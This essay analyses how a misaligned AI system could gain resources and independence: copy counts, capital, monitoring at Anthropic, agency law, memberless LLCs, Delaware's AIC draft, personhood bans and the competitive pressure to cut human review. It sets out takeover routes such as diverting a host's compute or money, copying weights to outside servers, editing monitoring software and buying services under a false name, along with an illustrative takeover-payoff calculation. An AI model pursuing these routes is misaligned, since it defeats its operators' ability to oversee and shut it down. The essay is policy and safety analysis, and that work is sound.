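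A developer pays to train a model once and can then load it onto as many chips as it has. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, and an extra copy costs only chip use and electricity for as long as it runs. Cortés, by contrast, had to persuade, bribe or capture every man he added, after somebody in Spain or Cuba had spent years raising him. The East India Company constantly had to replace the men it lost.

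Copies have some disadvantages too. A new copy starts without any information about the project it is joining and must get it from a person or another copy. It also needs hardware for as long as it works, whereas a settler with land could eventually feed himself.

Agents can already start other agents when their software allows it, usually to split up a large task. The new copies run on the servers of the host (the institution whose resources an agent uses, with or without permission), and the cost goes to the same account. Running a copy somewhere else is much harder because it would require hardware outside the host's control and the model's weights, the huge file of numbers that training produces. An agent normally has no access to this file and just exchanges text with a server that holds it.

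### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then wrote the blog Cold Takes, considered an AI system that could do any job a person can do from a computer. He estimated that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He argued that so many skilled workers would be a danger to civilisation if they turned against it together, even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

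Karnofsky took his numbers from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The number of operations needed for training would therefore be enough to run a single copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

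Both inputs were guesses with a very wide range. His figure for the compute needed to run a copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training compute was about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. He wrote that using her central assumptions throughout would have given more copies, but at a later date.

Readers asked Karnofsky whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies of the model. He replied that a developer able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked. That seems right for a company that owns its chips, since it still has them when training ends. A company that rents chips has to keep paying for them, so it can run copies only while investors or customers are willing to fund it.

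### The same calculation with recent numbers

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. How many copies of a model that much computing could run also depends on how much computing each copy needs.

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and many large models use only some of them for any given token. Developers rarely disclose how many parameters are active in their leading models, so the figure of 200 billion used here is an assumption. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 400 billion. At 50 tokens a second, running one copy of the model takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second.

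5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 2.5 × 10¹³ seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is enough for about 800,000 copies to run day and night for a year. If the training run took three months, the same hardware at the same rate could run about 3.2 million copies at once for the next three months.

This is about 1/400 of Karnofsky's figure, because his imagined system took 2,000 times as much compute to train but only five times as much to run.

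The real number would be lower than 800,000, because chips do less useful work per second when they generate text than when they train. In training, they stay busy by processing long passages all at once. When writing a reply, they produce one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch the active parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, so they spend much of the time waiting for data. Operators partly make up for this by serving many conversations together, but long conversations and fast replies limit how many they can fit. The two-operations rule also leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer.

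| Change to the assumptions | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 800,000 |
| 400 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion | 400,000 |
| 25 tokens a second instead of 50 | 1.6 million |
| Ten times as much training compute | 8 million |
| Chips a quarter as efficient as in training | 200,000 |
| 400 billion parameters, 100 tokens a second and a quarter of the efficiency | 50,000 |

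The quarter is only an illustration, since efficiency varies a lot with the chips, the model and how long users will wait. The table shows that reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more, even with correct arithmetic.

ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. At 50 tokens a second each, that would be more than ten million copies working at once. The real number is probably lower, because Google's total probably includes a lot of work by small models and text that the models only read, which takes much less time than writing. Even so, a figure in the hundreds of thousands for one large model does not seem too high by comparison.

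A copy in this calculation is not a worker in Karnofsky's sense. At 50 tokens a second, it writes more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than any person, but it may be unable to finish jobs that a person finds easy. The 800,000 figure also measures capacity rather than actual use. If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform all wrote continuously at that speed, they would use less than 4 per cent of that capacity.

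If those agents spent 1 per cent of their running time on unauthorised work, they would do as much of it as 300 copies working full time, which is a lot of labour for a fraud or a break-in but very little for taking over a country.

### Capital

Four companies account for much of the investment in AI. At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, slightly less than they had planned in July (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

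This spending uses most of the cash the four companies bring in. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year. They have also made long-term commitments. Google told investors that it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon and Google both expect to spend significantly more in 2027.

Companies are also turning to outside investors. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

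Anthropic pays for compute with money from customers and investors. Its 10 November filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. The company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the coming year, with nothing left for salaries or other expenses. Anthropic planned to raise another $84.6 billion, after fees, by selling shares.

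Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which all have large contracts to supply Anthropic, planned to buy some of its shares in a $26 billion private sale. Merchants in Cuba similarly helped finance Cortés by selling him goods on credit.

Customers already pay most of the running costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its customers covered about 96 per cent of its operating costs. Its net loss was far larger, mostly because of an accounting charge on bonds convertible into its shares. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year.

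None of this money belongs to an AI system. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust will elect most of the board. People at the company decide how much to spend on chips and what to use them for. In one week in July, for instance, about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research went to safety work.

AI agents mostly spend money by running up charges that someone has agreed in advance to pay, for the tokens they use and any chips they rent through a cloud account. Some users also give agents a payment card or access to a purchasing system. In each case, an agent could redirect money until it reaches the spending limit or the account holder reads the statement. Agents might also influence much larger sums by advising the people who set budgets. A manager who accepts an agent's recommendation to buy more computing is spending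 the company's money lawfully, but the agent needs a person to agree each time.

Hosts do not always know who is using what they sell. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These probably included rival developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue, that share is around $2 billion. These were paying customers, so the figure is weak evidence about theft. But it suggests that a developer can supply a great deal of AI work without knowing its purpose, and an AI system with money and a false name might buy some of it.

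### Who holds the passwords

The host owns or leases the hardware, issues the passwords, sets the budgets and can switch the agents off. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by agents on the internal platform before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reach a person.

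The numbers show that people at Anthropic rely on software to find the few cases they review themselves. The numbers don't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through. Agents write most of the company's code, so if that includes the software for accounts and monitoring, Anthropic's control also depends on the agents leaving that software intact.

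Several companies can turn off some copies of a model, but few can turn off all of them. A data centre's owner can cut the power to its building, and a customer can close its account, but the model keeps running elsewhere. The developer can turn off the most copies, since it can withdraw the model from every service it controls.

The chips that an AI agent uses stay in the host's building, and the host can cancel a password in seconds. The governor in Cuba, by contrast, had no way to recover the sails and rudders that Cortés took from Narváez's ships. An agent could keep what it diverted only by moving it beyond the host's reach, for example by copying the weights to outside servers or sending money to an account that the host could not freeze. For this reason, Karnofsky expected hostile AI systems to need property of their own, an "AI headquarters" safe from shutdown, even if they already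 had hundreds of millions of copies at work.

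## Who answers in law for what an AI system does?

An AI agent has to divert compute or money through somebody else's account because it has no legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties of its own. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) explains that only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and the law recognizes only two kinds of person, humans and artificial persons such as corporations. The Delaware Code's definition of "person" for limited liability companies covers trusts, estates and foreign governments but does not mention software.

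Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, has the same limit. According to Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, American law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. An "AI agent" is therefore not legally an agent. It acts through the accounts, contracts and permissions of its operator, the company or person that puts it to work.

### Renting a server

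Suppose a clothing shop uses an AI agent to keep its website running. The agent expects more visitors during a sale, so it logs in to the shop's account with a cloud provider and rents a server for a week at $2 an hour. The contract is between the shop and the provider, on terms that somebody at the shop accepted when opening the account, so the shop owes the $336. If the server leaks customers' addresses, the customers will complain to the shop.

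The shop can cancel the rental, and the provider can close the account if its terms allow. The model's developer can cut off the agent, but the rented server would keep running at the shop's expense until somebody at the shop noticed.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, a shop's software can place a binding order without anyone at the shop approving it. The Act dates from the late 1990s. Scholz (2018) writes that its purpose was to make sure courts would enforce contracts made with basic automation, such as a program that reorders stock.

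Now suppose the shop had told the agent not to rent anything without asking, but the agent rented eight servers for a purpose of its own. The provider sees the same password and payment card as before. If a human employee had done this, the shop would probably have to pay, because a business that lets someone appear to have authority is usually bound to outsiders who reasonably rely on that appearance. A court might extend that rule to software or treat the agent as a tool the shop chose to use, and the shop would probably have to pay in either case.

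The law is not fully settled. Scholz finds only a "tenuous case" under accepted contract law for enforcing some of the contracts that algorithms make. But she warns that the Act's wording could make all such contracts binding just because they are electronic, which would create opportunities for fraud and market manipulation. She would rather draw on agency law.

Disobedience matters more between the shop and whoever disobeyed it. The shop could sack a disobedient employee, sue him or report him to the police, but an AI agent has no wages or property to lose. The shop might have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract. Claudio Zucca, an economist who studies AI liability, argues that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their models' defects cause (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

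This arrangement is useful to a misaligned AI system up to a point. The provider is being paid, so it has little reason to ask what the eight servers are for. But the shop has every reason to question the bill once it reads it, and can then cancel all eight.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A Canadian small-claims case shows what happens when a company denies responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia.

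In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

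Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step, since earlier cases had dealt with tools programmed in advance. The decision is also a modest precedent. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The chatbot was probably much simpler than a current AI agent, since the conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

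The airline also lost because Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested and monitored its system carefully might win a similar case. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises this problem for advanced agents, since a victim may struggle to prove that any particular person or company was at fault when an agent commits a crime by itself. The victim might then have nobody to collect from, even though the operator would still control the agent's accounts.

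### A company with no people in it

An AI system that has no legal personality might still be able to use a company that does. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this with a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, are not normally responsible for its debts. They can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement, the contract that governs how it runs.

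A human founder registers an LLC and gives it some assets. The founder then adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to act on a program's output, and resigns as a member without appointing a successor. The LLC can still own property and make contracts, but it has no human owner. Bayern (2014) pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that software could by then also use Bitcoin to handle money without a bank.

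In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argues that a program could "emulate" many of a person's rights in private law without becoming a person, because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, warned that companies controlled by a program instead of a person would make AI much more dangerous. He expected them to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is the greatest advantage. A company would also give the program an identity, so it could trade and grow rich without its customers knowing that no person was behind it.

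Renting servers through a company without members would be an important step for a misaligned AI system, because no operator would have the right to cancel them. A clothing shop that uses an AI agent can cancel the agent's servers because the shop rents them. If a company without members rented them instead, the provider could still close the account and a court could freeze the money.

Some critics say courts would never allow it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists their reasons, which are that his reading of the statutes strays too far from legal experience, that judges will fear robots taking over the world, and that the law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all three as predictions about what courts will do. Bayern (2019) also wrote on an Oxford law blog that an LLC with no members is hardly different from one with thousands who can act only unanimously.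 He thinks one permissive state would be enough, since other states generally accept the law of a company's home state on its internal affairs. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he described recent statutes in Vermont and Wyoming as almost safe harbours for his techniques.

Registries are another possible barrier. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. That would stop only an agent acting alone, so it wouldn't block Bayern's method, which starts with a human founder.

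Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about what some statutes permit, but it rests mainly on their wording. A judge hearing a fraud case against a memberless company would have strong reasons to read that wording differently. Banks also usually want to know which people own or control a company before they open an account. A misaligned AI system might find it easier to pay a person to act as owner, which needs no new legal theory.

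### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware may soon let AI agents run companies openly. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of firm called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The legislature could consider it when it returns in January 2027. The bill matters beyond the state because 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 were incorporated there in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

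An AIC would own property and make contracts in its own name, with an AI agent as its manager. Its one member would put in the capital and would not normally be liable for its debts. The member would be liable for using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or for letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The member could also lose this protection by leaving the company short of capital. AICs would operate only in a 30-month pilot, and a state committee would decide which to admit.

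Legal fault often depends on what somebody knew or intended, which has long made it difficult to hold software responsible. The draft would also have the law presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can derive from its training, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. An injured customer could use those presumptions against the company without explaining what happened inside the model.

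Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state, and Nay's firm, Norm Ai, leads the state's partnership with industry on the plan. They argue that banning AI-run businesses would not work and would push them offshore, whereas a legal form gives injured people someone to sue. They write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft is more restrictive and would let only the member bring a case in the company's name.

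Most critics have focused on the owners. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. According to Zucca's abstract, new AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a risky business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for serious harm. If they all ran on the same model, one defect could make them fail together.

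In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report on the plan, Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Christopher Bruner, a business-law professor, complains in the same report that the state has no overall strategy for dealing with the consequences.

An AIC would be a poor refuge for an AI system trying to escape its owner. The member could retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time. A company left without a member would dissolve automatically, so Bayern's last step would end the company. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down, and the legislature could repeal the whole scheme at any time. However, these safeguards depend on the member paying attention, even though the attraction of an AIC is that the member doesn't have to run it.

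### Personhood bans and the case for AI rights

Other states are moving in the opposite direction by banning legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covered animals and environmental entities. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

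The newer bills go further than the Idaho law. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marriage as well as personhood. Similar bills in Ohio and Wisconsin would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

The bans change little for now, since AI systems were not legal persons to begin with. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from granting AI systems personhood in a future case. The bans also leave open whether an AI agent may run a company, which is already a legal person. A state could therefore ban AI personhood and still have the kind of AI-run company that worries LoPucki.

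Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who study AI and law, argue for giving advanced AI systems a few rights, mainly to own property and make contracts. One reason is accountability, since a court can fine a system only if it owns something. Another is that rights might prevent a conflict. A misaligned AI system expects humans to retrain it or shut it down if they discover its aims, and humans expect it to resist. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even though both would do better by trading. Promises to cooperate do not help much if no court will enforce them. With property and contract rights, an AI system could sell its work and keep the proceeds, which would give it a reason to keep the peace.

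Whether rights would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system and a failed one nothing. Without rights, waiting is worth 5, because humans may retrain the system at any time. With rights, waiting is worth 40. A system that gives itself a 20 per cent chance of success values an attempt at 20, so it would attack without rights but not with them. If it put its chance above 40 per cent, it would attack either way. Rights would therefore work best on systems that were not yet very dangerous, and the property those systems earned might raise their chances later.

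Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject even limited rights for AI. They argue that almost any right, including the right to run a company without people, starts a slide towards humans losing power. They want the law to require human control of AI systems, a register of them, and decisions that people can read in court. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but concedes that a rogue system might use property and contracts to accumulate wealth or political power. It adds that a powerful enough system might do this without any legal status.

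The dispute is partly about whether AI systems would respond to fines and profits as companies do, and AI Frontiers admits that nobody yet knows. Rights would protect a secretly misaligned system as well as an honest one. That is acceptable if Salib and Goldstein are right that the system would then have less reason to attack, but if they are wrong, the law would have given it the beginnings of an independent base.

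### Acceptance without rights

An AI system can gain legitimacy through ordinary use even if it has no legal rights. Tennessee's ban on AI personhood does not stop a business there from letting an AI agent answer customers or pay suppliers, and people get used to such systems by dealing with them.

Everyday acceptance of AI systems can also affect what the law expects of people. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that relying on the chatbot was reasonable and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He was protecting a customer, but the same habit of reliance would help a misaligned AI system. For example, the owner of the clothing shop will probably stop reading every bill if the shop's agent has ordered sensible servers for two years.

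A shop owner's trust in an AI agent gives it less legitimacy than Cortés had. His soldiers thought he had a right to command them, but an owner who trusts an agent with the servers doesn't think it has a right to them. That trust makes the owner slower to discover misconduct, but gives them no reason to keep the agent after discovering it.

The East India Company's charter gave it rights that it could assert in court in its own name, as it did against the unlicensed trader Thomas Sandys. An AI agent has no such rights to assert against an operator who cancels its password.

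| | East India Company | AIC under Delaware's draft | AI agent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights? | The Company | The AIC | The operator |
| Who can go to court to enforce them? | The Company | The member, in the AIC's name | The operator |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The Crown or Parliament | The member, a court or state officials | The operator |

A developer's legal rights can protect its AI system from outsiders nearly as well as legal status of the system's own would. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer without good reason may be breaking a contract, and police usually need a warrant to search a company's servers. If a government ordered a developer to stop running a profitable model, the developer could challenge the order in court, and a judge might let the model keep running until the case ended. The developer would be defending its business, but if the model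 were misaligned, it would benefit too. It would lose that protection once the developer wanted to shut it down.

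## Why do developers give AI systems more resources and autonomy?

A developer would go to court to keep a profitable model running. The profit motive also affects how many copies the developer runs, what tools it gives them and how often a person has to approve their actions. Managers can have good business reasons to give a useful system more compute and fewer checks, even when they don't know whether it is misaligned.

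### What a developer gains

Developers sell much of their models' work by the token, so they earn more when customers run more agents. A customer can run only as many agents as its staff can supervise. Suppose an employee can manage five agents if she has to approve every step, but fifty if she looks only at their finished work. With fewer approvals, the developer could sell her company about ten times as many tokens.

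Approvals also take time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study Anthropic published about its own workplace, where agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's input. Without waiting, a session would take a fifth as long. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the next spring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who faced "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

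These delays matter more as the agents get faster. Suppose a software project takes 100 days: 50 to write the code, 30 for people to review it and 20 for everything else. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project still takes about 56 days, and review takes up more than half of them. Without human review, it would take about 26 days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

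A developer can also use its models to build better models, which could give it a lead over its rivals. Its rivals hope to do the same, so a developer that slows down alone expects to lose customers and investors to them. A public statement from July 2026, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in full, said companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by themselves.

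### A simple decision rule

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to let its agents work with fewer human checks. The firm expects to gain v from the change. There is a probability p that the change leads to a disaster, which would do total harm L, and the firm would bear a share s of that harm. If the firm cares only about its own profits, it goes ahead when

v > s × p × L

Society as a whole gains only when

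v > p × L

As an invented example, suppose v is $2 billion, p is 1 per cent, L is $1 trillion and s is 5 per cent. The firm's expected cost is 0.05 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $0.5 billion, so its expected net gain is $1.5 billion. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, five times v.

| Probability of disaster | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society | Does the firm go ahead? | Does society gain? |
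|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | No | No |

With these numbers, society should refuse any risk above 0.2 per cent, but the firm will accept a risk of up to 4 per cent. The gap depends entirely on s. Limited liability caps what a company and its shareholders can lose, so s tends to fall as the disaster grows. Even the example's 5 per cent would cost the firm $50 billion.

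Competition can raise v. Suppose $1.6 billion of the $2 billion is business that the firm would otherwise lose to a rival with more autonomous agents. If the rival held back, the firm would gain only $0.4 billion by going ahead, which is less than its expected cost of $0.5 billion, so it would hold back too. Two firms could therefore both go ahead even though both would prefer that neither did. The $1.6 billion also isn't a gain to society, since it only moves from one company to another. But customers usually get more from a service than they pay for it, and v leaves that out.

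The rule also leaves out that executives might have their own reasons for caution, since a takeover would harm them and their families too. It also doesn't account for executives having to guess p, which means the firm with the lowest guess will tend to move first, whether or not that guess is right.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic has expressed more public concern about AI risk than most companies, so its safety policy is a good place to look for evidence of this pressure. The first version, published in September 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

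Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

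Version 3.0 still includes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would hold back its own until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good. In both cases, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, where the decision rule predicts the most pressure. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the July version still had an appendix on competitors.

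In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a security standard that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

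Many outsiders saw a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider such commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to do nothing on safety that would interfere much with its business. Anthropic's argument is awkward because every developer can use it. If they all do, none of them pauses, and each can cite the others as its reason. Anthropic also gave up the commitment before the situation it feared, in which one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, had arisen, as it conceded.

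### How much autonomy has grown

The best-known figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. It also found that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that some people misread the 80 per cent figure as a share of the engineers.

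Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy for progress and admits that its figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the real gain, according to Tom's Hardware. The June report also included a test in which models chose a better next research step than a human had in 64 per cent of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree with that conclusion.

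Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to a measure of autonomy. It rates research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of the work under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

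Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating. A model might rate its own contribution generously, or staff might describe their work differently once they became proud of using AI. I think a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large for these biases alone to explain, though I have little trust in the exact figure. Like the count of agents, the index doesn't show what the agents can access.

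In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and staff interviews from an eleven-week investigation. Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants.

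Staff thought the effect was much larger. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

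The November findings are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. So the competition that encourages the speed-up also limits what outsiders can learn about it.

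Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period later than 2018–2024, so its result doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0 of the policy, crossing it would commit Anthropic to more logging, testing and outside review, but not automatically to a pause.

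While METR was still investigating, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The two-firm example predicts that a firm will want everyone to slow down while it continues to speed up on its own, even though this looks hypocritical.

### Commercial reasons for restraint

Firms bear most of the cost of ordinary mistakes, so following the decision rule often means keeping humans involved. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and wrongly pays one in a hundred, at an average loss of $300, for a total of $30,000. If an employee can check every refund for $2 each and catches every error, the shop spends $20,000 on checks and saves $10,000 overall, so it has a financial reason to add them even if no regulator requires it.

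The business case for AI is also weaker than the enthusiasm for it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents said AI had any effect on their company's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as the year before.

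The 40 and 37 per cent describe different groups, and the second covers all kinds of AI, so we can't work out from the survey what share of the firms scaling agents profit from them. Respondents also gave their impressions, not audited results. Even so, a large rise in the use of agents with no rise in reported earnings suggests that many firms have yet to gain much from them. One in five respondents said running costs had already constrained their use of AI. In the 2025 survey, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent in the new survey said it had.

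Despite poor returns, about 60 per cent of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the next year. In TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, McKinsey says that companies' conviction in AI is growing faster than the returns they can attribute to it. In the decision rule, v is the gain a firm expects, so a company that overrates its agents will give them more autonomy than its accounts justify. Five of the 58 customers that Anthropic interviewed for a November 2026 study had even dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI, according to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*.

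The companies that profit most from AI seem to want both agents and control over them. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6 per cent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their company's earnings and called its value significant. In most business functions, these respondents' companies were over three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. There were only 92 such respondents, and well-run companies may do better at everything. But the result counts against the idea that the market rewards whoever removes the most checks.

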